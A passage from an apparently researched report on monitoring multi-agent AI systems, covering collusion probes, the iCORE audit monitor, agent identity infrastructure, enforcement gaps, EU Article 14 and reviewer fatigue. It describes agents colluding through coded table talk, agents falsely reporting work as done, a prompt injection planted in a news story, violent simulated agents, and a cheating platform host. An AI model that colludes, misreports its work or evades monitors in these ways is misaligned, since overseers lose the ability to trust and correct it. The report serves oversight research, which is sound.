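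Groups with plain instructions showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. When agents were also told to think about what the others might do, their contributions complemented each other and were aimed at the target. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that in these experiments synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination. High scores are therefore hard for a monitor to interpret, because they may only mean that a team is doing its job.

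Another of Riedl's measures takes how well the group's current error predicts its next error and subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts it. This measure can miss coordination among similar agents. Suppose the group's current error provides 1 bit of information about its next error, and each of ten similar agents provides the same 0.3 bits. The calculation subtracts the same 0.3 bits ten times, giving −2 bits even if some real synergy is present.

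A marketplace that records every seller's prices could run these tests without access to the sellers' models or private messages. It would need long records, because estimates of information measures tend to be too high when samples are small. Riedl reduced each guess to high or low partly for this reason. Prices are already numbers, but for agents that write code or send email, somebody would have to decide what to count.

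### Reading several models' internal activity

Agents that collude secretly can hide signals in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads only their messages may find nothing. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, use the models' internal activity instead:

1. They record each agent's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.
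2. They train a probe, a small classifier, on runs in which some agents colluded and others did not. The probe gives each agent a score.
3. They combine the scores into one number for the group.
4. They flag the group if that number exceeds a threshold.

Combining the scores is difficult because nobody knows in advance which agents might collude. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, and 20 agents can form over a million. One rule takes the highest score. Another assumes that two of the four agents collude and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. For scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0, the rules give 2.0 and 1.8. But if all four agents collude and each scores 1.9, the second rule gives zero. Rose and colleagues found no rule that worked best everywhere.

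In one test, two agents played blackjack as a team. One counted cards and told its partner when to raise its bets, using a code they had invented before the game and disguised as ordinary table talk. For each of four openly available models, the best rule for detecting collusion reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reading the conversation worked much less well. Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every run as collusion, including the honest ones, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*.

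The probes were less reliable on other unfamiliar tasks, such as sabotaged code reviews and share-price manipulation. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best rule caught only 38% of the colluding runs. The probes also performed poorly when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one such experiment, pairs of agents sometimes approved each other's work even though a software fault kept them from checking it properly. The best of five rules reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues could not say whether these agents had colluded on purpose or had just shown poor judgment.

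Mohsin and Rahman investigated what such probes detect. In the original training data, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe trained in the original way could not distinguish the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but mostly by detecting the instruction, since its AUROC fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the text that the models processed.

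The timing of an evaluation can also inflate its results. In the committee scenarios that both teams used, colluding agents tried to steer a vote. A simple rule that flagged votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it detected nothing beforehand, when an overseer could still have acted.

Probes may still be useful where an overseer cannot see an agent's instructions, for instance after someone has hijacked it. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into models instead of instructing them to collude, and their probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Transcripts would often have been little help, because in 57% of the committee attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's chosen option before the vote. But a probe they trained on agents' decisions to join or refuse caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false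 alarm rate, and more training examples did not improve it.

All of this requires access to every agent's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone running an openly available model, but a company that rents a closed model through an online service does not. When agents from different developers work together, nobody may be able to read the activations of all of them.

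### Auditing who owes what

A group can also fail without any hidden intent, because an agent reports work as done when it isn't or nobody takes responsibility for a task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, built a monitor for this called iCORE. It keeps three linked records:

- The cooperation graph records what the agents did and produced, such as messages, code and test results.
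- The obligation graph lists each piece of work, who is responsible for it and its status, such as blocked, submitted or accepted.
- The audit map connects each change in the work to the action that caused it and the evidence that justifies it.

iCORE uses these records to check whether evidence supports every claim about the work, and whether some other available agent would be clearly better suited to each piece. Its quality score is the average of the two pass rates. If evidence supports three of four pieces and two of the four are with a suitable agent, the score is (75% + 50%) / 2, or 62.5%. Suppose an agent reports that a program passed its tests but there is no test result. iCORE refuses to record the work as accepted and sends a diagnosis to an agent with the authority to propose a repair.

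The tests used structured tasks with three agents each. Four simpler systems served as baselines. Their agents received no monitoring information, only the record of interactions, only the record of obligations, or the assessment of a language model that had read the trace. A passive version of iCORE gave agents all three records but no diagnoses. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, and its top row takes the best baseline in each column:

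| System | Quality, controlled runs | Task result, controlled runs | Quality, language-model runs | Task result, language-model runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best baseline | 0.738 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.495 |
| iCORE, passive | 0.684 | 0.638 | 0.586 | 0.356 |
| iCORE, with diagnoses | 0.799 | 0.789 | 0.850 | 0.667 |

The passive version had the fullest record but still did worse than the best baseline in every column. The improvement came from returning diagnoses and checking repairs. The task results are a fairer comparison than the quality score, because that score uses iCORE's own definitions and iCORE's software rejects any repair that would lower it for the affected work.

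The experiments were small. The language model had only half a billion parameters and chose from a fixed set of possible actions. iCORE also assumes that agents are trying to cooperate, so the results provide little evidence about collusion. Any organisation that controls the whole workflow could run iCORE, but would first have to specify what counts as work and as valid evidence. It would catch the purchasing overspend only if someone had made the remaining budget a condition for accepting an order.

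### Telling similarity from coordination

Agents built on the same model may act alike without coordinating. When 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents created branches with the same name, a monitor that looked for matching behaviour would have flagged them, though nothing suggests they had agreed on the name. The remedy for matching behaviour depends on its cause. Closing a private channel might stop agents from colluding, but it would not help when copies of a model react alike to the same event. Staggering their actions might help, and the Cooperative AI Foundation includes desynchronisation and limits on agents' action rates among the tools it would like to fund.

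Riedl's distinction between redundancy and synergy helps here, because copies that merely choose alike produce redundancy, but it does not rule out the influence of an outside event that all the agents respond to. Shifting the agents' actions in time breaks their alignment with that event as well as with one another. A group's original record could therefore score higher than its shuffled one because every agent was following the same news.

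Probes can also mistake honest teamwork for collusion. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose internal state differs from that of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of agents that had refused to collude and 76% of agents that were coordinating honestly. It flagged 19% of agents with no special instructions.

Part of the disagreement is about what collusion means. Rose and colleagues count agents as colluding if they communicate and then take harmful actions as a group, and observing one another's past actions counts as communication. By that definition, the sellers in Anthropic's experiment that matched prices through public listings were colluding. A commonly used definition also requires a secret agreement and an intention to work together, which would be much harder to show for those sellers.

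The most direct way to tell whether agents are coordinating or just behaving similarly is to rerun them without their messages. If they still behave in the same way, the messages did not cause the behaviour. Rose and colleagues include such a causal condition in their strict definition of collusion but drop it from the version they use, because overseers cannot always run the comparison. It is feasible in a test environment, but no one can replay a day in a live market with the messages removed.

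### Partial records and unfamiliar groups

A joined trace is easiest to obtain when one organisation governs every agent, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call singular governance. They distinguish this from federated governance, where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. When agents operate across companies, each company may hold only part of the record, and companies rarely join their logs. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts this limitation and asks for methods that work from partial observations, preferably with privacy-preserving tools.

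For a shared budget, this is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the four purchasing agents belong to different companies that do not want to reveal their spending to one another. The first company adds a secret random number, say 50,000, to its own 9,000 and passes on 59,000. The others add their spending in turn, giving 68,000, 77,000 and 86,000. The first company then subtracts 50,000 and announces the total of 36,000. Everyone learns that the group is over budget, and none of the numbers passed along reveals any one company's spending by itself. Two companies could still work out what the company between them had spent by comparing their numbers, so a real system would need stronger protection.

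Other group checks vary in how much they would expose. Riedl's tests can work from a series of highs and lows, which is far less revealing than a transcript. Failure attribution is harder to do privately because it depends on the content of each step, which may be what a company wants to protect.

Joining the records would not show what normal behaviour looks like, and a false alarm rate holds only for groups similar to those used to set the threshold. Mohsin and Rahman set a probe's threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on committee votes, and the rate rose to 2.5% when they used the same threshold on code reviews. When they set the threshold on code reviews and used it on committee votes, the rate rose to 4.0%. Resetting the threshold on honest runs of the new task would correct this without any examples of collusion, but whoever resets it has to be confident that those runs are honest.

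Rare events are a problem here too. If one run in 1,000 involved collusion, the 38% recall and 1% false alarm rate that Rose and colleagues report for unfamiliar tasks would make about 26 of every 27 flags false. A monitor may do better by accumulating evidence as a group works. Rose and colleagues describe a method that starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each round by a number reflecting the new evidence. They choose these numbers so that, for an honest group, each averages no more than 1 whatever happened in earlier rounds. An honest group's score then has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however many rounds the monitor checks. If collusion doubled the score each round, a monitor with a threshold of 100 would flag the group after the seventh round, when the score reached 128. The method suits agents that work together for days better than agents that meet once, and Rose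 and colleagues leave large-scale tests to future work.

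## The case for building oversight into the systems agents share

When agents from different companies interact, usually no single organisation can collect every agent's record. A retailer can't put a monitor on its supplier's agent, and neither company can rely on the other's safeguards. Supporters of a third approach conclude that checks must be built into the systems where agents interact and the protocols (shared formats and rules) they use there.

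Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, use "unruly swarms" to mean populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict, even if each agent has been aligned separately. They illustrate the problem with a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back. The other ten carry on and come home with the only catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Captains who ignore a warning can at least lose money or reputation, whereas no comparable authority holds agents to account. Bariach and Law still want developers to train safe agents, but they want equally serious investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

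In Chan and colleagues' comparison with driver training, shared checks correspond to the traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras that affect all drivers, whoever taught them. The ledger that rejects the third purchase order is like a traffic light because it works regardless of how the four agents reason. But the comparison slightly overstates the case for shared checks, because a public authority installs traffic lights and fines drivers who ignore them, and nobody has that authority over agents on the internet.

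### What each component adds

To step in, an overseer has to know which agent acted, who is responsible for it and what it was allowed to do. Inside one company, the software that runs the agents can usually supply this information. When agents from different companies interact, Chan and colleagues want separate pieces of infrastructure to supply it.

Identity binding verifies who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. This gives the overseer someone to contact. It also makes it harder for one person to pose as many people. One fraudster did this by using fake accounts to stream computer-generated music, and took millions of dollars from Spotify.

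An agent ID identifies one running instance of an agent, with its own history, tools and memory. The model's name isn't enough, because two instances of the same model can serve different users and behave differently. Logins and internet addresses aren't enough either, because a login works with only one service and several users may share an address. IDs can also connect worker agents to the agent that started them. A group monitor needs this connection to join its records and recognise an attack divided among several copies of a model.

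Certification attaches claims to an agent's ID that others can check, such as which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after use. A monitor can then compare the agent's actions with its certificate. The issuer must be able to revoke the certificate, since its claims may become outdated while the agent runs. Some claims are impossible to certify, including that an agent will never break a safety rule.

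An agent channel is a separate interface to a service, for agents only. If harmful instructions start spreading from agent to agent, the service can close the channel while people continue to use the ordinary interface. The channel can also require an ID from every agent, which would be difficult on a website open to people and ordinary software.

Structured messages put facts such as price and quantity in fixed fields, so ordinary software can check them without interpreting prose. The sender can also sign each message, which lets the recipient verify who wrote it but not whether its content is safe. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites a test on a system of six agents in which measures of this kind, along with cleaning messages at each boundary, cut the success rate of planted instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%.

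The company that deploys one agent can't see what that agent's messages do to another company's agent, but incident reporting lets the second agent report it. For agents that run on a private computer with no provider monitoring them, such reports may be the only warning. Whoever receives the reports has to filter out false ones, which agents may become good at writing.

### A disputed order

Suppose a retailer tells its agent to buy 50 chairs at $90 each, a total of $4,500. The agent passes the job to a worker agent, which mistakenly orders 500 from the manufacturer's agent. The chairs arrive, and the retailer refuses to pay $45,000.

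Without shared systems, the manufacturer has a record of the conversation, with an account name and an internet address. The retailer has a log showing that its main agent asked for 50. Both records may be accurate, but each company could have edited its own, and neither proves to the other company that the worker acted for the retailer. The manufacturer's monitor had no reason to flag a large sale.

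With the components in place, the same order goes differently:

1. The manufacturer's agent checks the worker's ID, which links the worker to the main agent and, through identity binding, to the retailer.
2. The attached certificate states that the agent may spend up to $10,000 without a person's approval.
3. The order arrives as a signed, structured message. Software compares the total of $45,000 with the limit and holds the order.
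4. The request for approval reaches the retailer's purchasing manager, who notices the extra zero.
5. If the chairs go out anyway, both companies have the same signed message. Either can file an incident report that names the worker, and the two can use it to agree on a rollback.

The software would still accept a smaller mistake, such as an order from the worker for 100 chairs at a total of $9,000. The signed message would prove what the worker ordered but not what the retailer wanted. A contract or a court would still have to settle who pays, and Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding does not by itself allocate liability.

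### Standards in late 2026

Protocols for communication are further along than systems for identifying agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe two of them, MCP and A2A, as being in wide use, though they give no figures. The table lists these and some of the newer efforts:

| System | Purpose | Origin or host | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools | Anthropic introduced it in 2024 | In wide use |
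| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Carries messages between agents | Google introduced it in April 2025; the Linux Foundation has hosted it since June 2025 | In wide use; version 1.0 came out in 2026 |
| KYA-OS | Identifies agents across different protocols | Decentralized Identity Foundation | Framework with a working group |
| Agent Authorization Protocol | Grants narrow, short-lived permission for calls between agents | Draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Draft |
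| AUDIT | Traces delegation and interaction between agents | IETF | Exploratory session |

KYA stands for "know your agent". The Decentralized Identity Foundation announced the framework's present name in April (*DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, 2026). The AUDIT session took place at the IETF's 127th meeting, where two established groups also discussed how to identify agents. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) points out that much of this was familiar, because standards bodies have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades.

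Governments are at an early stage too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October, as the second post in a series. Other bodies working on AI standards include the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), ISO, IEEE and the OpenID Foundation. The W3C and the IETF duplicate each other less than one might expect, according to Flanagan's *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026). But Edwards, chief executive of two companies competing in the field, calls the competition between protocols for communication, tools, payments and identity a "land grab" in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (2026).

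This means the retailer's and manufacturer's agents could probably exchange messages today, but the manufacturer could verify the worker's ID only if both companies had chosen compatible identity systems.

### From flagging an action to stopping it

A certificate with a $10,000 limit has no effect unless some software refuses orders above that amount. Much of the debate about this comes from *Emergence World*, a simulated town that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built to study agents over long periods. They ran five worlds of ten agents for 15 days, with the same roles and rules but different models. The town's constitution, the agents' instructions and the tool descriptions all included rules against theft, violence and arson, but nothing enforced them. In the world running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and committed none of these crimes. In the world running on Grok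 4.1 Fast, the agents turned violent, and all ten were dead within four days.

The software enforced other limits in the town. For example, an agent could vote only at the town hall. Akkil and colleagues argue that dangerous tools need this kind of limit, because software can block a call even when a model doesn't follow its written instructions.

In September, *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) named the missing step the "enforcement gap". The title refers to the failures in Emergence World, but Wang experimented outside it, on individual agents that check their own plans before acting. Wang planted unwanted steps in the plans and compared two settings that used the same check. In one, the software logged any warning and carried on, and the unwanted steps went through in 48.3% of runs. In the other, a warning stopped the agent, and the unwanted steps went through in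 10.8% of runs. The second setting also halted 1.6% of harmless tasks.

The reasoning behind the test is simple:

chance of stopping an unwanted step = chance of flagging it × chance of halting after a flag

If the software never halts, the check has no effect, whether it catches 71% of unwanted steps, as Wang estimated, or 95%. Wang goes too far in treating every step that the software doesn't stop as a success for the attacker. That assumption predicts success rates of 100% without enforcement and 29% with it. The observed rates were far lower, partly because models sometimes dropped the unwanted step by themselves. A better estimate starts from the 48.3% success rate observed without enforcement. Stopping 71% of those attacks would leave about 14%, which is close to the 10.8% that Wang found with enforcement.

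Halting helped less when the software couldn't interpret the warnings. In a larger set of tasks, this let unwanted steps through in 31.7% of runs with Grok-4.3. Wang also had another company's model do the checking. Unwanted steps then went through 10.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% when models checked themselves. The comparison is weak because all of these failures involved just one of the three models tested, but it doesn't support the hope that a reviewer from another company will have different blind spots.

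Wang found the gap in all five agent frameworks tested, but Codex and Claude Code already avoid it by holding back a risky action until their reviewer has approved it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues provide a closer test of rules that apply between agents. The software behind Emergence World isn't public, so they rebuilt a smaller version with ten Grok agents and 39 tools. Four of the tools were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. They compared ways of enforcing the rules in five runs each:

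| Enforcement | Crimes in five runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 191 |
| Punishment if a report is upheld, with uncertain proof | 267 |
| Punishment if a report is upheld, with a signed record as proof | 260 |
| Software refuses the action | 0 |

Agents reported few crimes in these runs because they had to walk to the police station. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues let them report from anywhere, 92% of reports were proved with the signed record, compared with 42% without it, and agents committed fewer crimes with the record (118 compared with 154). Punishment still had little effect on punished agents, which typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time. Signing every action without enforcement didn't clearly reduce crime either.

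The zero in the last row is to be expected, since software that refuses four tools will record no use of them. The failure of punishment is more informative, but that result comes largely from one agent. Anchor, whose instructions called for conflict through "physical confrontations", committed 90% of the crimes in the runs shown in the table. All the agents used the same model, and each run covered only two or three simulated days. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol they were testing, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

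Real harm is also harder to define than the use of a tool named for a crime. The order for 500 chairs used a legitimate tool with the wrong number. Even in the simulation, when Hyland-Wood and colleagues allowed a limited number of crimes, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and then started punching. Agents could still mislead one another or conspire through permitted messages. The experiments therefore support refusing actions that someone can define precisely in advance, but provide little evidence about collusion.

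### Writing down what is allowed

In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) divide oversight into five layers: a readable record of what the agent does, a specification of what it may do, a barrier between the agent and the things it can affect, evaluation, and escalation to people. They argue that the specification is the underdeveloped one, and that the rest depend on it. A barrier needs a rule for what to refuse, and a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning needs one for what to flag.

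Kumar and Jha's main example is an invented financial firm whose assistant reads the news and drafts emails to clients. Someone hides an instruction in a news story, and the assistant drafts an email telling a client to send money to an account. A busy manager sends the email. The log records everything, and the assistant uses only the tool it was meant to use. According to Kumar and Jha, the firm lacked a rule that the software could check, namely that news may inform a summary but may not lead to a recommendation that the client act.

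That rule is harder to check than they suggest, because software would have to decide what counts as a recommendation. A narrower rule could forbid emails from including any account number taken from a news story. It would be easy to enforce and would have stopped this attack, but it would miss one that used a phone number instead. Writing specifications often involves choosing between what people mean and what a machine can reliably test.

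Kumar and Jha find that people who write specifications for AI lack four things that mature engineering fields have:

- a shared vocabulary
- principles of good design
- standards for combining rules from different teams
- procedures for changing and retiring rules

Kumar and Jha base this on an informal look at existing systems and leave a structured survey for later. They acknowledge partial solutions, such as Cedar (a language for writing access rules) and Constitutional AI (which trains models on written principles). Their prototype, CARMA, is meant to use one specification for enforcement, evaluation and escalation, but it is still in development and covers only agents that move and transform data.

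Being able to combine rules matters most when agents from different companies deal with each other. A retailer's spending limit is useful to a manufacturer only if both define it the same way, and one might count tax and delivery while the other doesn't. Someone also has to maintain the rules, because a limit that made sense for office supplies may be wrong once the same agent starts buying furniture.

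Specifications could also help monitors that watch single agents. With a rule against overwriting shared history without explicit approval, Anthropic's reviewer would not have to guess whether the user had consented. But few users write such rules before asking an agent to tidy up code, so a monitor will still have to infer much of what they want.

### The problem of adoption

An oversight layer helps even the first company that installs it, but an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. If companies deal with one another at random and 20% of them have adopted an identity system, both sides will have it in only 4% of deals. At 70% adoption, the figure is still only 49%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation with few resources might do better to start with something that works without adoption by others.

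Companies don't meet at random, however, and a large marketplace that requires IDs covers every deal on its site at once. It has reason to require them, because fake accounts are expensive and customers may prefer to know that a person is responsible. It could also build on existing logins, such as Google accounts, which already work on many other companies' sites. Channels built for agents could attract users by being faster and allowing more requests than the ordinary website, but this advantage shrinks as agents get better at using websites designed for people.

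One drawback of relying on large platforms is that a dominant company may gain from an ID or reputation system that doesn't work with its competitors' systems. Chan and colleagues compare this to restaurant reviews, where a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google.

### The threat to privacy

Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what this means for the people the agents act for. If an agent uses one ID to shop, book doctor's appointments and write to journalists for the same person, anyone who obtains the logs could link these activities. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked logs could help attackers choose valuable targets, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

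They answer that an agent can be traceable without making its user's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under agreed conditions, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. In other cases, it may be enough to prove that some real person is responsible. The chair manufacturer needs to know that somebody will answer for the order, but not which manager approved it.

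This moves the risk to the intermediary, which attackers may target and governments may pressure. Shared records also create a privacy risk. In the system Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested, every party keeps a copy of every entry, including anything private that an agent writes there. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't be appropriate for every use of agents.

### When the shared system fails or cheats

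Certifiers can be careless or dishonest. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often skipped checks it claimed to make. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from certification. They suggest outside oversight of certifiers and rules requiring certifiers to disclose how they work.

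The company that runs a shared platform may also favour its own agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this by dividing their ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform. While the host was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then programmed the host to let its own agents commit crimes, to delete the evidence and to file false complaints. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed, but upheld all 55 of its own false ones. No agent proposed removing any of the host organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it.

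As a remedy, they tested removing the host, so that each organisation kept its own copy of the record. An organisation's action went ahead only if every other organisation accepted it as valid. A complaint succeeded only if every organisation except that of the accused found the crime in its copy. The same cheating then led to no crimes and no false convictions.

This worked because there was always an honest third organisation to consult. The dispute over chairs involves only two companies, so the same rule would leave the accuser as the only judge. The companies would need a neutral third party, or a rule that the accuser must produce the message signed by the other side. The experiment also included no attacks on the protocol itself.

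A shared system can also do damage by accident, and widespread use makes it hard to replace. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks on the internet, lets any network claim to have a route to another, without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country sent out faulty routing information and took the site down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version of the protocol that makes these claims verifiable. Chan and colleagues therefore want agent infrastructure to come with workable procedures for updating it.

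## The case for human review and the limits of reviewers

In the chair example, software held the order because it exceeded a limit, but it took a purchasing manager to notice the extra zero. The manager knew roughly how many chairs the company needed, could refuse the order and would have had to answer for a bad decision. Supporters of human review want a person in this position wherever agents do anything important, with automated monitors finding problems and gathering evidence but leaving the decision to that person.

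The main reason for human review is accountability, since nobody can sue, fine or dismiss an AI system. *Better together*, a legal article on the EU's AI Act, makes this point and adds that people can correct a system's biases and errors and respond to individual circumstances with empathy. The accountability argument holds even where an automated reviewer catches more dangerous commands than people do, as Anthropic's did, but only if the human reviewer can understand the agents and override them.

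### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act makes this a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Whoever supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
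- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The supplier has to provide for this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

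None of this applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in certain sensitive fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's note, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, Article 14 will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Suppliers are still waiting for detailed guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished technical standard for high-risk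 systems, which concerns quality management.

Many agents will fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk, but not ordinary coding agents. The four purchasing agents that shared a budget would normally fall outside Article 14 too. Companies that use such agents can largely decide how much human review to have.

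Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that, even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to put oversight measures into practice. Suppliers must design those measures and explain them to deployers, and deployers must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues also think Article 14 is naive about agents, because it assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and that someone can stop or reverse it. An automatic kill-switch works only if its designers anticipated what should trigger it, and reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to.

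### Before, during and after an action

*AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight. If an agent screens job applications, retrospective oversight means that a recruiter reads rejections after the agent has sent them. Real-time oversight means that the recruiter can stop a rejection before it goes out. Continuous oversight means that someone monitors the whole system for weeks or months and might notice that it has started to reject far more older applicants.

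Retrospective oversight comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing an outsider, making a payment or changing a live database. The paper concludes that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, someone must be able to intervene before the action. Waiting for approval can hold up a lot of work, so the paper suggests that software should let the agent continue with any steps that don't depend on the one under review.

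A person who has to approve everything may stop paying attention. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that approval provides no oversight once it becomes routine. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative in which people control the agent by specifying what it should do before it acts and inspecting the result afterwards. Software developers already work much like this.

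### How developers oversee their agents

Most research on human oversight concerns what people ought to do. To find out what they actually do, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work at least once a week, and 12 used them daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews covered what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and the answers fell into four forms of oversight:

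| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control in advance | Set permissions, listed what the agent must never delete, wrote standing instructions | They felt they had little real control and knew little about how the agent worked |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the work into small tasks, supplied pieces of code | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
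| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs and reasoning, watched for runs that took unusually long | Explanations could be confidently wrong, and correcting a running agent often failed |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests, asked for fixes | The code was unfamiliar and plentiful, and every fix meant reviewing it again |

Live monitoring was rare, and most of the developers never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When an agent went off course, one developer found it easier to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again than to redirect it.

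Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, and they had found ways to do less of it. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the agents agreed, though agreement is weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes.

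Relying on the plan is particularly risky when agents delegate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. The retailer could have approved a good plan for buying the chairs and still missed the extra zero, which appeared only when the worker agent placed the order.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. The sample was small and drew heavily on one company, so the study can't show how common these habits are. It also describes experienced people giving agents small tasks in mid-2025, and overseeing many agents that work for hours is probably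 harder.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

The developers' shortcuts are part of the evidence for a broader argument by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, published in August. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", in several steps:

1. An agent produces more material than its user can follow and keeps asking for permission. The user starts to approve requests without reading them closely, which is called approval fatigue.
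2. Automation bias makes the user more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. So does anchoring, the tendency to agree with a proposal seen before forming one's own view.
3. Over time, users who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill needed to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails.
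4. If developers train models on users' approvals, tired users may teach models to write confident plans that are easy to approve, whether or not the plans are good.

The evidence for these steps varies. Approval fatigue fits Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Much of the evidence on skill loss comes from other uses of AI and automation, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call that study initial evidence. Their evidence on how developers oversee agents comes largely from the interview study, and Passi co-wrote both papers. The fourth step is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential feedback loop.

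Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much. A third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that training on users' preferences can't be relied on to produce such models, because users often prefer agreeable and confident answers that make them less sceptical.

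The first objection has some merit, since reviewers may well learn where agents tend to go wrong. But experience probably won't help them read the two-hundredth flag of the day as carefully as the first.

### A thousand flags a day

Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each take 500 actions a day, and ten of these 100,000 actions are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and a person spends two minutes on each flag:

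real flags = 10 × 95% = 9.5

false flags = 99,990 × 1% ≈ 1,000

reviewing time = 1,009 flags × 2 minutes ≈ 34 hours

Fewer than 1% of the flags are real. Five full-time reviewers would each read about 200 flags a day, of which about two would be real. Almost all of this work comes from false alarms, and the load changes with the false alarm rate as follows:

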